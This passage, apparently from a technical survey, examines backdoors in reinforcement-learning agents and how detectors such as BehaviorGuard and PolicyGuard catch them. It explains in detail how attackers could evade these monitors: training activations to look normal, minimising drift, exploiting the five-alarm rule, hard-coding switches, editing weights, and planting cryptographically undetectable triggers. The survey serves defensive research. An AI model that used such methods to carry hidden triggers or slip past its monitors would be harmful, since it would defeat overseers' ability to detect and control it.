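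Rare but harmless situations could cause false alarms because they may also produce unusual activations. The clean episodes in the lava tests came from the same random generator as the ones used to set the limits, so the 3% false alarm rate is weak evidence of how the detector would perform in unfamiliar conditions. A self-driving car with such a detector might hand control to the driver mostly in difficult traffic.

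A lasting change in the environment, such as a new camera, could push many neurons outside their limits at once. The defender would then need to collect new clean data and be sure that no trigger was present during collection. The projection and the prediction model have the same weakness, since both learn what is normal from clean runs.

A state-dependent trigger is less of a threat to this detector than to STRIP, because the detector only needs triggered states to differ from clean ones, not to resemble each other. An attack like BAFFLE, which has no single target action, might be harder to detect if it shifts different neurons a little in each state. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis tested neither kind of attack.

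The most serious threat is an attacker who trains the network to keep its activations looking normal. A dishonest vendor could add a training penalty for triggered states that push a neuron outside its clean range. An attacker who can only poison the data would find this harder. A similar approach has worked against STRIP on image classifiers, but no one has tested it against this detector.

The detector would be easy to evade because it checks each neuron separately. An attacker could keep every neuron within its limits and still produce combinations that never occur in clean play, such as one neuron rising while another falls when the two normally rise together. A defender could look for these combinations with the Mahalanobis distance, but an attacker who expected this could add that distance to the penalty. The defender still has an advantage, because the vendor must finish training before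 the buyer chooses which layer to watch and what to measure there.

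## Detecting triggered states from the agent's actions

A backdoor helps an attacker only if it eventually changes what the agent does, whatever the trigger. Two defences from 2026, BehaviorGuard and PolicyGuard, therefore monitor the agent's behaviour while it runs. BehaviorGuard uses the probability of every action at each step. PolicyGuard needs only the observations and the chosen actions, so it can also monitor a black-box policy.

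### BehaviorGuard's drift score

The defender first records clean runs and computes the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the probability the policy gives to each action $k$. At run time, BehaviorGuard compares the current probabilities $p_{t,k}$ with these averages. Yu and colleagues first express each difference in standard deviations,

$$z_{t,k}=\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

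and then take half the sum of the squares over all $K$ actions as the drift score:

$$D_t=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{t,1}^2+\dots+z_{t,K}^2\right).$$

They also add a tiny constant to $\sigma_k$ to prevent division by zero.

Suppose an agent can stay or move. In clean runs, the average probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the agent now gives probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, each is 1.9 standard deviations from its mean, and the score is

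$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1.9^2+1.9^2\right)=3.61.$$

The defender sets the alarm threshold for single steps at the 95th percentile of clean scores. If the clean probabilities were normally distributed, that threshold would be about 3.84, so a score of 3.61 would not raise an alarm.

BehaviorGuard also judges whole runs:

1. It averages the drift score over the run.
2. It estimates how common each score is with a smoothed histogram and computes the tail statistic, which is the share of steps with unusually rare scores. A score counts as rare if its estimated density is below the 5th percentile of the densities in clean data.
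3. It expresses the average and the tail statistic as standard deviations from their clean means, adds them, and divides by $\sqrt{2}$.
4. It flags the run if the result exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs.

If a run's average drift is 2 standard deviations above normal and its tail statistic is 3 above, the combined score is $5/\sqrt{2}\approx 3.5$.

The tail statistic could miss a long attack, because the published algorithm builds the histogram from the run under test. If the trigger is on for half the run and produces nearly the same score each time, the histogram contains too many of those scores for them to count as rare. The average drift could still reveal the attack.

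Two-player games need another measure because clean agents' drift scores vary widely with their opponents' behavior, while agents with a *BACKDOORL* backdoor have unusually uniform scores. Yu and colleagues therefore add the density change rate, which measures how much the estimated density changes from one step to the next. At a false positive rate of 1%, the full detector caught 88% to 92% of triggered episodes in three games, compared with 45% to 52% without this measure. Oddly, the paper lists extending its action correction to continuous actions as future work, although the robots in these games already use continuous actions.

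### Intervening after five alarms

BehaviorGuard changes the agent's actions only after five successive steps have exceeded the threshold. Then, while the alarms continue, it has a 0.5 probability of replacing each action with the most common action at the same time step in clean runs.

Suppose a trigger stays on for 20 steps and every step raises an alarm. The agent carries out the action chosen by its backdoored policy in the first four steps and, on average, in half of the remaining 16, so the attacker still controls about 12 of the 20 actions.

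The replacement action depends on the time since the episode began, not on the ball's position. At step 300 of a Breakout game, the most common clean action may be to move left even if the ball is landing on the right. Such replacements might still help by interrupting an agent that keeps repeating one bad action. Yu and colleagues vary the replacement probability and the number of alarms required, but they don't test random replacement actions, which would show whether the recorded sequence matters.

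### How much performance BehaviorGuard restores

In four Atari games, BehaviorGuard's AUC (the same measure as AUROC) was above 0.90. To compare defences across games with different scoring, Yu and colleagues also measure how much lost performance each one restores:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{defended score}-\text{poisoned score}}{\text{clean score}-\text{poisoned score}}.$$

The clean score is the average score in games without the trigger, the poisoned score is the average with the trigger but no defence, and the defended score is the average with both. A recovery of 0 means the defence did not improve the score, and 1 means it restored the clean score. In Breakout, the clean, poisoned and defended scores were 445.3, 33.1 and 517.8, which gives a recovery of 1.18.

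Recovery exceeds 1 when the defended agent does better under attack than the original agent did without the trigger. SHINE can achieve this because it retrains the agent, which may improve its play. BehaviorGuard's Breakout result is harder to explain, because the defended agent averaged 517.8 with the trigger and 465.2 without it, and removing a backdoor should at most restore the agent's performance without the trigger. The replacement actions may have improved its play, or the difference may reflect variation between the trained policies.

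The table shows average recovery under four kinds of attack. The reward-constrained attack is the inception attack by Rathbun and colleagues. In the single-agent sequential attack, a patch appears in each corner of the screen in turn over four steps. In the team version, the trigger is a sequence of actions by several agents.

| Defence | Ordinary attacks | Reward-constrained | Sequential, single agent | Sequential, team |
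|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| SHINE | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| BehaviorGuard | 1.05 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

BehaviorGuard and SHINE did about equally well on ordinary attacks, but BehaviorGuard did better on the other three attacks, where BIRD and SHINE had trouble recovering the trigger.

The projection defence by Bharti and colleagues did poorly in the same experiments. In Breakout, the protected agent scored 212.2 without the trigger and 220.7 with it, both about half the normal score. But in their timing test, Yu and colleagues calibrated the defence on only ten episodes of at most 2,000 steps, far less data than Bharti and colleagues had used. If the performance test also used ten episodes, the defence had too little data to work as designed.

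BehaviorGuard took 35 minutes in total, 18.8 for calibration and 16.2 to play 1,000 episodes, compared with 6.75 hours for SHINE and 1.32 hours for BIRD. An undefended agent played the same number of episodes in 13.75 minutes, so monitoring slowed the agent by about 18%. SHINE runs only once, and the agent then plays at normal speed. At these rates, SHINE would take less total time than BehaviorGuard after roughly 150,000 episodes.

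### PolicyGuard: how unfamiliar is this behaviour?

PolicyGuard measures how far the agent's behaviour is from anything it did in clean runs. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and the variance of that prediction. The variance is small near the model's training examples and larger far from them.

*PolicyGuard* sets up and runs the detector as follows:

1. Collect 20,000 episodes in a clean environment, keeping at most 200 steps of each.
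2. Train a recurrent network, which reads a run step by step, to summarise the observations and actions up to step $t$ as a list of numbers $h_t$.
3. Train a Gaussian process together with this network to predict the episode's final reward from the summaries.
4. At run time, use the variance of the prediction as the alarm score.

The model measures the similarity of two summaries with the kernel

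$$k(h,h')=\exp\left(-\frac{\|h-h'\|^2}{2\gamma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical summaries and approaches 0 as they move apart. Here $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. In a simplified model with one clean reference point $z$ whose value is known exactly, the variance is $1-k(h,z)^2$. With $\gamma=1$, a summary at distance 0.5 from the reference point has a variance of 0.22, and one at distance 2 has a variance of 0.98. The real model learns many reference points.

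It also uses a summary of the whole episode, which isn't available while the agent is still playing. PolicyGuard fills in the missing steps with endings from clean runs. To test step 40 of a 200-step episode, it joins the agent's first 40 steps to steps 41 to 200 of a clean run. It repeats this with other endings, computes the variance at step 40 each time, and averages the middle half of the results. Using fewer than 64 endings made detection noticeably worse. PolicyGuard can therefore produce a result at every step, whereas SHINE needs the complete episode.

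### Test results and hard-coded backdoors

*PolicyGuard* compares the detectors on three Atari games with patch triggers and four two-player games with triggers made of an opponent's moves. It tests both trained backdoors and hard-coded ones, in which a simple rule switches from a clean policy to a separate losing policy when the trigger appears. The table gives average AUROC for individual steps. SCALE-UP, another defence from image classification, checks whether a prediction stays the same when the defender scales the pixel values.

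| Detector | Patches, trained | Opponent's moves, trained | Patches, hard-coded | Opponent's moves, hard-coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.878 |
| STRIP | 0.900 | not tested | 0.482 | not tested |
| SCALE-UP | 0.841 | not tested | 0.476 | not tested |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.796 | 0.826 | 0.810 |
| Neural Cleanse (black-box version for hard-coded) | 0.714 | not tested | 0.500 | not tested |
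| PolicyCleanse | not tested | 0.718 | not tested | 0.503 |

STRIP did best on ordinary patches, although it was designed for images with correct labels. It has an advantage over PolicyGuard because it uses the action probabilities. PolicyCleanse's 0.718 is consistent with its perfect results in the original paper, where it classified whole policies rather than picking out individual steps as it had to here.

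When the backdoor was hard-coded, four of the six methods did no better than chance. *PolicyGuard* explains that these backdoors bypass the learned network, so searches that rely on it find nothing. A search like PolicyCleanse also needs partial responses to near misses to make progress, and a rule that requires the exact trigger gives none. STRIP doesn't search for a trigger. It probably fails because blending two frames alters the patch so that the patch no longer matches the rule, and the clean policy responds normally.

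Hard-coded backdoors are realistic if the user can access the agent only through an interface, because someone who has the program could notice the rule and the second policy.

Several choices in the experiments make PolicyGuard's scores hard to interpret. The clean steps appear to come from clean agents and the triggered steps from backdoored agents, so differences between the agents may have helped the detector. Comparing triggered and ordinary steps of the same backdoored agent would have been a better test. The trigger's timing could also have raised or lowered the scores. The trigger started with probability 0.2 at each step and then stayed on, so it would have started within the first ten steps in about 89% of episodes. If the clean steps came from the whole episode, the detector was partly comparing early steps with later ones.

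The experiments test early detection, because they count only the first four steps after the trigger appears. *PolicyGuard* reports that a backdoored agent usually needs at least seven bad steps to fail in Atari and ten in the robot games.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

*PolicyGuard* also tested the detector on an inception attack. The detector had a recall of 0.753 and a false positive rate of 0.101 in Pong, and 0.796 and 0.097 in Breakout. The test data contained equal numbers of clean and triggered steps, but triggers would be much rarer in deployment.

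If one Pong step in 1,000 is triggered, 100,000 steps include 100 triggered ones and 99,900 clean ones. At the measured rates, the detector raises about 75 true alarms and 10,090 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{75}{75+10{,}090}\approx 0.7\%.$$

Better recall would hardly help, because even if the detector caught all 100 triggered steps, still only about 1% of its alarms would be real. At the measured recall, the false positive rate would have to fall by a factor of 134, to about 0.00075, for half of the alarms to be real.

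Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described the same problem for programs that look for break-ins on computer networks. If a share $p$ of events is malicious, and the detector has recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{pR}{pR+(1-p)F}.$$

In Axelsson's example, a small network produces a million log records a day, and 20 of them come from intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that catches all 20 can raise only about one false alarm per 100,000 clean records. Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring a detector with many false alarms. An automatic defence would act on the false alarms, interfering with about a tenth of the agent's normal steps.

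Requiring several successive alarms, as BehaviorGuard does, can help a great deal, depending on whether false alarms come singly or in groups. The table shows the effect of such a rule on the 99,900 clean Pong steps. The middle column is calculated assuming that false alarms are independent, and the last column assuming that 80% of them are followed by another at the next step.

| Successive alarms required | Clean steps that meet the rule, independent false alarms | Clean steps that meet the rule, clustered false alarms |
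|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,090 | 10,090 |
| 2 | 1,019 | 8,072 |
| 5 | 1 | 4,133 |

If errors were independent, requiring five alarms in a row would almost eliminate false alarms and still catch most long attacks. At a recall of 0.753, a trigger lasting 20 steps would produce such a run about 84% of the time. But false alarms probably cluster, because successive frames are similar and PolicyGuard's summaries carry over from one step to the next. Neither PolicyGuard nor BehaviorGuard reports how strongly they cluster.

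The rule also delays the defence. If an Atari agent fails after seven bad steps, a defence that acts on the fifth alarm has very few steps left to prevent the failure.

A trigger that lasts a single step may never produce five alarms. BadRL needs its trigger in very few frames, so it might go undetected, but Yu and colleagues did not test BehaviorGuard against it. An attacker who knows the rule could also show a trigger for four steps, remove it for one, and repeat, though this might fail if the agent keeps behaving abnormally while the trigger is removed.

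### Does a backdoored agent look abnormal?

BehaviorGuard compares each step with an average over all states, so it can miss an action that is normal on average but wrong at a particular moment. The example agent stays with an average probability of 0.6 and moves with 0.4. When the ball is about to land to one side, a clean policy might give moving a probability of 0.8, which produces a drift score of 4. If a backdoored policy gives moving only 0.4 in the same state, its drift score is 0. BehaviorGuard runs the policy's most probable action, so the backdoored agent stays and misses the ball without raising an alarm.

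The score is even less informative when a policy gives one action a probability close to 1 at every step. Suppose such a policy chooses each of four actions equally often. Each action's probability then has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the drift score is 2 at every step, whichever action the policy chooses. The AUCs above 0.90 show that the tested Atari agents were not like this, but a defender should check how concentrated a policy's action probabilities are before relying on the score.

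Yu and colleagues also claim that a backdoor inevitably shifts the action probabilities even when the trigger is absent. A hard-coded backdoor is a counterexample, because the agent uses an unmodified clean policy until the trigger appears. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas and colleagues plant backdoors by editing a finished network's weights. They prove that the difference in performance on clean inputs becomes harder to detect as the weights on the backdoor's path get smaller. This result concerns performance, not action probabilities, but it suggests that an attacker can limit changes in normal behaviour. If a defender calibrates BehaviorGuard on the suspect policy's own clean runs, any constant shift becomes part of the baseline.

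PolicyGuard evaluates each action together with the observations and the preceding steps, so it could detect an ordinary action that does not fit the current state. *PolicyGuard* includes a theorem that triggered steps have higher expected uncertainty than clean ones, but it assumes that the summaries of triggered steps lie farther from the model's reference points, which is close to assuming that the detector works.

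The proof also contains an error. It infers that a triggered step must have higher uncertainty if it is less similar to every reference point, which is not always true. Suppose there are two reference points with a similarity of 0.9 to each other. A clean step has a similarity of 0.8 to both, and a triggered step has similarities of 0.75 and 0.5. Leaving out the model's uncertainty about its values at the reference points, the variance for similarities $a$ and $b$ is

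$$1-\frac{a^2+b^2-2(0.9)ab}{1-0.9^2}.$$

This gives 0.33 for the clean step and 0.28 for the triggered one, even though the triggered step is farther from both points. The experiments are therefore better evidence for PolicyGuard than the theorem is.

The Atari tests of PolicyGuard don't show how much of the evidence comes from the agent's behaviour. PolicyGuard receives the observation with the patch in it, and the patch itself may raise the uncertainty. Showing the same patch to a clean agent would have separated the two effects. Random noise in the observations also noticeably reduced detection once its magnitude exceeded 0.2, which could be a problem for robots with noisy sensors.

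Neither detector was tested on triggers whose pattern the attacker computes from the current state. BehaviorGuard's tests covered patches, patches that move between corners, textures, and sequences of actions by opponents or teammates. PolicyGuard's tests covered fixed patches of 3×3 to 6×6 pixels and opponents' moves lasting 5 to 20 steps. In principle, a state-dependent trigger should not make BehaviorGuard less effective, since its score ignores the observation. Such a trigger might help an attacker evade PolicyGuard if the pattern made the observation look more familiar.

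### Plausible actions with the wrong goal

A related experiment on robots suggests that behaviour is weak evidence when each malicious action looks normal. *TMT* (2026) studies vision-language-action policies, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. In one attack, GoBA, seeing a particular box makes the robot pursue a different goal, but it still approaches objects and opens its gripper as it normally would.

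*TMT* calibrated its detectors on clean runs from three tasks and tested them on seven others. ReDiffuser, which looks for unusual execution, caught every triggered run under an attack that disrupts the robot's movements, but only 15% of those under GoBA. Five detectors of this general kind had AUCs between 0.14 and 0.63 on GoBA. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector tended to score triggered runs as more normal than clean runs of unfamiliar tasks.

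STRIP's result on GoBA shows why AUC alone can mislead. Its AUC was 0.94, but with a threshold set on the three familiar tasks, it caught only 4% of triggered runs, with no false alarms. When the defender could calibrate the threshold on clean runs from all the tasks, STRIP caught 80% of triggered runs and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones. The scores separated triggered from clean runs reasonably well, but the original threshold was wrong for the new tasks. BehaviorGuard also sets its thresholds from clean runs, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a change such as a new opponent may require recalibration.

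TMT's own detector uses the network's internal activity instead of the agent's actions. On GoBA, it caught 83% of triggered runs and wrongly flagged 9% of clean ones. The study did not test BehaviorGuard or PolicyGuard.

### Attackers who know the detector

*PolicyGuard* tested two adaptive attackers, one of which targets players in two-player humanoid games. This attacker adds noise to the victim's normal actions until their uncertainty matches the typical clean level of about 0.035. The attacker then chooses a random sequence of the opponent's moves as the trigger and trains the victim to respond to it with the noisy actions.

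The backdoor did not work at poisoning rates up to 40%, including the usual 20%. Above 40%, the trigger became effective, but the victim won noticeably fewer normal games. After the defender refitted the Gaussian process, triggered steps also had much higher uncertainty than clean ones.

In Breakout, another attacker tuned the patch to keep PolicyGuard's uncertainty low. After the defender refitted the model, the AUROC was 0.837, compared with 0.869 for ordinary patches. *PolicyGuard* suggests that the patch was fitted too closely to the old model, and that the agent's bad actions led to unusual observations later.

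These attackers had to teach the victim a backdoor by poisoning its training. A dishonest vendor could instead hard-code a rule that switches to the noisy actions when the trigger appears. That would leave the agent's normal play unaffected and make the poisoning rate irrelevant. *PolicyGuard* tests hard-coded backdoors and adaptive backdoors, but none that is both. It is also unclear whether actions so close to the normal ones would do enough harm to interest an attacker.

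Yu and colleagues did not test BehaviorGuard against adaptive attacks, and they leave attackers who deliberately minimise drift to future work. Such an attacker could train the agent to keep its action probabilities near their clean averages whenever the trigger appears. In the example with the landing ball, the agent would then miss the ball and still have a drift score of 0.

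## Backdoors outside the training data, and backdoors proved undetectable

A data audit can only find a backdoor that leaves traces in the data. An attacker who tampers with the training software, edits the finished network, or supplies an opponent for the agent to train against may leave few such traces. In theory, an attacker can build a backdoor that no efficient test of the finished model can find.

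### A tampered part of the training program

TrojanentRL, an attack by Vyas and colleagues, is hidden in the rollout buffer, the part of the training program that stores trajectories until the agent learns from them. Developers usually download this code and seldom read it. When an observation has a white trigger in the corner, the malicious buffer alters the stored data so that the target action appears to earn more reward. Otherwise, it works normally. The attack poisoned 0.020% to 0.025% of 80 million training steps, about as much as TrojDRL.

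The environment's data are clean, so an auditor who inspects the environment or its log would find nothing wrong. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could still compare what goes into the buffer with what comes out. At a poisoning rate of 0.025%, about one row in 4,000 would differ. Comparing the buffer's code with the official release would be easier. The paper reports no test of either check.

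Vyas and colleagues argue that TrojanentRL survives every defence that retrains the agent, including BIRD and SHINE, because the defender would retrain with the same buffer. They did not test this, and the argument fails if the defender retrains with a clean copy of the software.

### Editing a finished policy

InfrectroRL, from the same paper, needs no training data. The attacker downloads a trained agent, changes some of its weights, and uploads it again under a similar name. The editing takes minutes on a graphics processor:

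1. The attacker chooses the trigger's pixels and picks one neuron in the first layer as a switch.
2. The attacker sets the switch's weights for all other pixels to 0, so that the rest of the image cannot affect it.
3. Each trigger pixel gets its highest possible value if its weight is positive, and its lowest if not.
4. The attacker adjusts the remaining weights and the bias so that the switch has a small positive output $\lambda$ for the trigger and almost always 0 for clean images.
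5. The attacker picks one neuron in each later layer and makes it amplify the signal, until the target action outweighs all others.

For an image with pixel values $s_n$, the switch's output is

$$\max\Big(0,\ \lambda-\sum_n |w_n(s_n-\Delta_n)|\Big),$$

where the sum covers the trigger's pixels, $w_n$ are their weights and $\Delta_n$ their values in the trigger. Suppose the trigger is four white pixels with value 1, each weight is 10, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The exact trigger gives an output of 0.1. If one pixel is 0.98 instead of 1, the sum is 0.2 and the output is 0. A defender who tries patches that are nearly right therefore gets no hint that they are close.

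Vyas and colleagues tested both attacks on six Atari games, with 150 episodes for each. "Kept" is the share of normal performance that remains without the trigger, "lost" is the share that disappears when the trigger is present, and "target" is how often the triggered agent takes the target action.

| Game | TrojanentRL: kept | Lost | Target | InfrectroRL: kept | Lost | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
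| Pong | 100% | 100% | 97.2% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Breakout | 97.8% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 100% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Q*bert | 89.5% | 70.9% | 31.3% | 85.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Space Invaders | 98.0% | 77.9% | 23.5% | 100% | 73.4% | 100% |
| Seaquest | 75.8% | 98.7% | 96.7% | 87.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Beam Rider | 91.3% | 92.2% | 100% | 94.4% | 75.6% | 100% |

TrojanentRL produced the target action less than a third of the time in three games. TrojDRL did about as badly in those games, probably because both attacks teach the backdoor through false rewards. InfrectroRL does not depend on the agent learning anything.

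They then ran SHINE and BIRD against InfrectroRL in three games. The table shows average scores after each defence, with TrojDRL for comparison.

| Defence and attack | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHINE, TrojDRL | 20.9 | 330.0 | 545.0 |
| SHINE, InfrectroRL | −20.4 | 5.0 | 190.0 |
| BIRD, TrojDRL | 20.0 | 275.0 | 548.0 |
| BIRD, InfrectroRL | −19.9 | 16.9 | 263.5 |

Both defences repaired the agents poisoned by TrojDRL but failed against InfrectroRL. BIRD failed because it relies on a value network that has learned from false rewards, and InfrectroRL uses no false rewards. The paper reports only final scores for SHINE, so it is unclear whether SHINE missed the trigger or found it but failed to repair the agent.

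A defender who can read the parameters might do better, since a first-layer neuron that responds to only a few pixels should look odd. The neuron activation detector by Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis could have trouble, because it counts how many neurons leave their normal range, and InfrectroRL needs only one in each layer. Flagging any neuron that was inactive in every clean run would work better against this attack. The simplest check is to compare a hash of the downloaded file with one from the agent's original author.

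### A training partner that loses on purpose

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, describe an attacker who touches neither the victim's software nor its data. A developer who trains an agent for a two-player game may download an opponent for it to practise against. In the attack, called SCAB, this opponent makes only legal moves:

1. It normally plays to win.
2. Now and then it performs the trigger, for example by doing nothing for four steps.
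3. It watches how the victim responds. A small network infers the victim's actions from the screen with over 99.5% accuracy.
4. If the victim responds with the backdoor actions, such as also doing nothing for four steps, the opponent loses on purpose until the victim has gained a set amount of reward. Otherwise it goes back to playing normally.

The victim thus learns to do nothing after the trigger, and any opponent who knows the trigger can later exploit this habit. The table shows results for one learning algorithm (PPO) when the opponent started the trigger with a probability of 3% during training. The last two columns give the victim's average return when later opponents never use the trigger and when they spend 30% of their time steps on it.

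| Game and network | Trigger success | Return, no trigger | Return, 30% trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, no memory | 34.4% | 15.3 | 9.4 |
| Pong, with memory | 48.0% | 14.1 | 3.7 |
| Boxing, no memory | 35.0% | 87.6 | 57.1 |
| Boxing, with memory | 91.3% | 82.6 | 13.1 |
| Surround, no memory | 67.3% | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Surround, with memory | 83.2% | 9.0 | 0.7 |

The paper's headline figures, a success rate above 90% and a loss of over 80%, come from Boxing with memory. The attack is much weaker in Pong, where a player can do well without paying attention to the opponent.

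The training record would pass all the usual checks, because the rewards are correct, the victim took the recorded actions, and the game followed its rules. The clues are in how the opponent plays. To lose, it avoids the ball in Pong and steers into the nearest wall in Surround. Someone who watched those moments might wonder why a good player suddenly played so badly.

Training statistics do seem to reveal the attack in Surround, although Liu and colleagues say they don't. Episodes averaged 1,241 steps in clean training and 1,837 under attack, and the 95% confidence intervals are far apart. In Pong, the agent without memory scored 18.9 after clean training and 15.3 after the attack. A developer would need a clean training run to notice either difference. The supplied opponent's software is also suspicious because it has to track its rewards and switch between behaviours, which an ordinary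 policy network does not do.

They tested no detector, and the only defence they tested was further training against normal players. After 128,000 steps, trigger success in Surround fell from 83.2% to 69.5%. Chen and colleagues group SCAB with attacks that use an opponent's moves as the trigger, the kind that Plan2Cleanse searches for. Finding a four-step trigger might not need a clever search, because with five possible moves, as in Surround, there are only $5^4 = 625$ sequences to try.

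### A backdoor that a deletion request activates

The attacker in *UBA-ORL* poisons the training data but keeps the backdoor mostly inactive until the agent has passed its tests. The attack exploits unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, for instance when a contributor asks for their data to be removed.

The attacker contributes two batches of trajectories to an offline dataset, both with the same trigger and the same high reward. The backdoor batch pairs the trigger with harmful actions, and the camouflage batch pairs it with normal ones. An agent trained on both has seen conflicting examples of how to act on the trigger, and mostly behaves normally. The attacker then asks the provider to delete the camouflage batch. Once the provider complies, the only remaining examples with the trigger are the harmful ones.

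The experiments used two simulated robots and three learning algorithms. In each test, the trigger appeared for up to 10 steps in a row. The table gives the return lost to the trigger, including for a control in which the provider instead deleted the same number of clean trajectories.

| Robot and algorithm | Before deletion | After deleting clean data | After deleting camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
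| Hopper, TD3+BC | 173 | 244 | 934 |
| Hopper, BCQ | 663 | 405 | 1,626 |
| Hopper, IQL | 936 | 787 | 1,110 |
| Walker2D, TD3+BC | 131 | 219 | 786 |
| Walker2D, BCQ | −106 | −303 | 877 |
| Walker2D, IQL | 217 | −154 | 464 |

On average, the trigger reduced the return by 10.1% before the deletion and 33.5% after it. For Hopper with IQL, the trigger already reduced the return by 26.0% before the deletion, so the camouflage hardly worked there. For Walker2D with BCQ, the larger reduction after the deletion is partly an artefact, because the return without the trigger rose from 1,716 to 2,654 while the return under attack barely changed, from 1,822 to 1,777.

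An auditor would see these figures only if they already knew the trigger. Otherwise, they would see only the normal returns, which rose in some cases and fell in others. An audit before the deletion request could still find the poison in the data. The two batches made up 10% of the episodes in five of the six cases and 15% in the other. Counting repeated values should reveal them, because every poisoned row has the same reward and the same six trigger values. After the deletion, the backdoor batch remains but makes up only about 2.5% to 5% of the data.

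Searching the policy might also work better if the defender repeated the search after the deletion. BIRD might recover the trigger before the deletion, because both batches link it to high rewards, but would classify it as harmless. The defender could detect the change by saving that candidate and testing it again after the deletion, although a 33.5% loss is far short of BIRD's 90% threshold. *UBA-ORL* suggests auditing responses to triggers before and after each request, but reports no test of any detector.

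The attack also requires a provider that lets contributors withdraw one batch of data while leaving another in place. A provider that deletes all of a contributor's data would remove the backdoor data too.

### Triggers made from digital signatures

All these attacks leave something that a defender could, in principle, find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask whether an attacker can leave nothing to find. They study classifiers, such as one that a bank uses to approve loans. They define a backdoor as two programs. The first trains the classifier and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change an input slightly so that the classifier labels it differently.

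The backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test that only queries the classifier can tell it from an honestly trained one. If $h$ is the honest classifier and $\tilde h$ the backdoored one, every efficient test $A$ must satisfy

$$\left|\Pr[A^{h}=1]-\Pr[A^{\tilde h}=1]\right|\le n^{-\omega(1)}.$$

The left side is the difference in how often the test raises an alarm. The right side shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power of $1/n$ as the security parameter $n$ (roughly the key length) grows. "Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

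Their simplest example uses a checksum. The attacker divides the input's numbers into $n$ groups and secretly chooses "odd" or "even" for each. The backdoor activates only if the count of non-negative numbers in every group matches the secret choice. The attacker can arrange this by changing the sign of at most one number per group. An input chosen without knowing the secret choices activates the backdoor with probability $2^{-n}$. With 100 groups, a tester trying a billion inputs per second for a century would have about one chance in 400 billion of activating it.

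The checksum's weakness is that the secret choices are the same for every input, so anyone who learns them can activate the backdoor too. The full construction replaces the checksum with a digital signature, the technique that lets a computer verify who issued a software update. A secret key creates signatures, and a public key can only check them. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Generate a secret key and a matching public key.
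2. Treat each input as two parts, a message and some less important digits.
3. Add a circuit to the classifier that checks whether the less important digits are a valid signature of the message. If they are, the circuit outputs the attacker's answer. If not, the original classifier answers as usual.
4. To activate the backdoor, sign the message with the secret key and write the signature into the less important digits.

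In a Breakout frame, the signature could occupy the last binary digit of each of 512 pixels, and the rest of the frame would be the message. Each of those pixels would change by at most one brightness level out of 255. When the ball moves, the message changes, so the old signature becomes invalid.

Signatures make each trigger so specific to its input that a defender who has captured a thousand triggered frames still cannot produce a trigger for a new frame, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. By contrast, a policy that learns a state-dependent trigger from poisoned data has to learn a rule from examples, and a defender with enough examples might learn the same rule.

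The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. A white-box defender who reads the network may find the checking circuit and learn that there is a backdoor, but still could not find an input that activates it.

Further training may not remove such a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same outputs but whose weights never change under gradient descent. A buyer who tried to fine-tune a completely frozen network would presumably notice that the training had no effect.

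### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the network

A second result covers white-box defenders, but only for certain simple models. One is a network with a single hidden layer of the form

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big),$$

where training sets only the output weights $w_i$ and the vectors $g_i$ are random. The attacker draws the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks random but has a hidden direction. Adding a secret vector to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the classifier's answer.

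No efficient test can find this backdoor, even if it uses all the weights and the training data, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard for quantum computers. A similar construction for networks with one random layer of ordinary neurons relies on the assumption that a weak, sparse signal is hard to find in random data.

In these constructions, the attacker follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A client who demanded proof that the supplier had trained correctly on clean data would still receive a backdoored model. The client would also have to supply or verify the random numbers.

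But the secret vector is the same for every input, so anyone who compares one triggered input with its original can activate the backdoor on any input. The 2022 paper leaves open whether a backdoor can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) claims both properties for networks that the supplier has obfuscated, meaning scrambled so that reading them reveals little, though a buyer might reasonably refuse a network in that form.

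### When defence is possible

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a game that gives the defender a better chance. The attacker chooses a function and then receives a trigger drawn at random from ordinary inputs. The attacker alters the function so that it gives the wrong answer on the trigger and almost nowhere else. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. A class of functions is defendable if the defender can nearly always tell.

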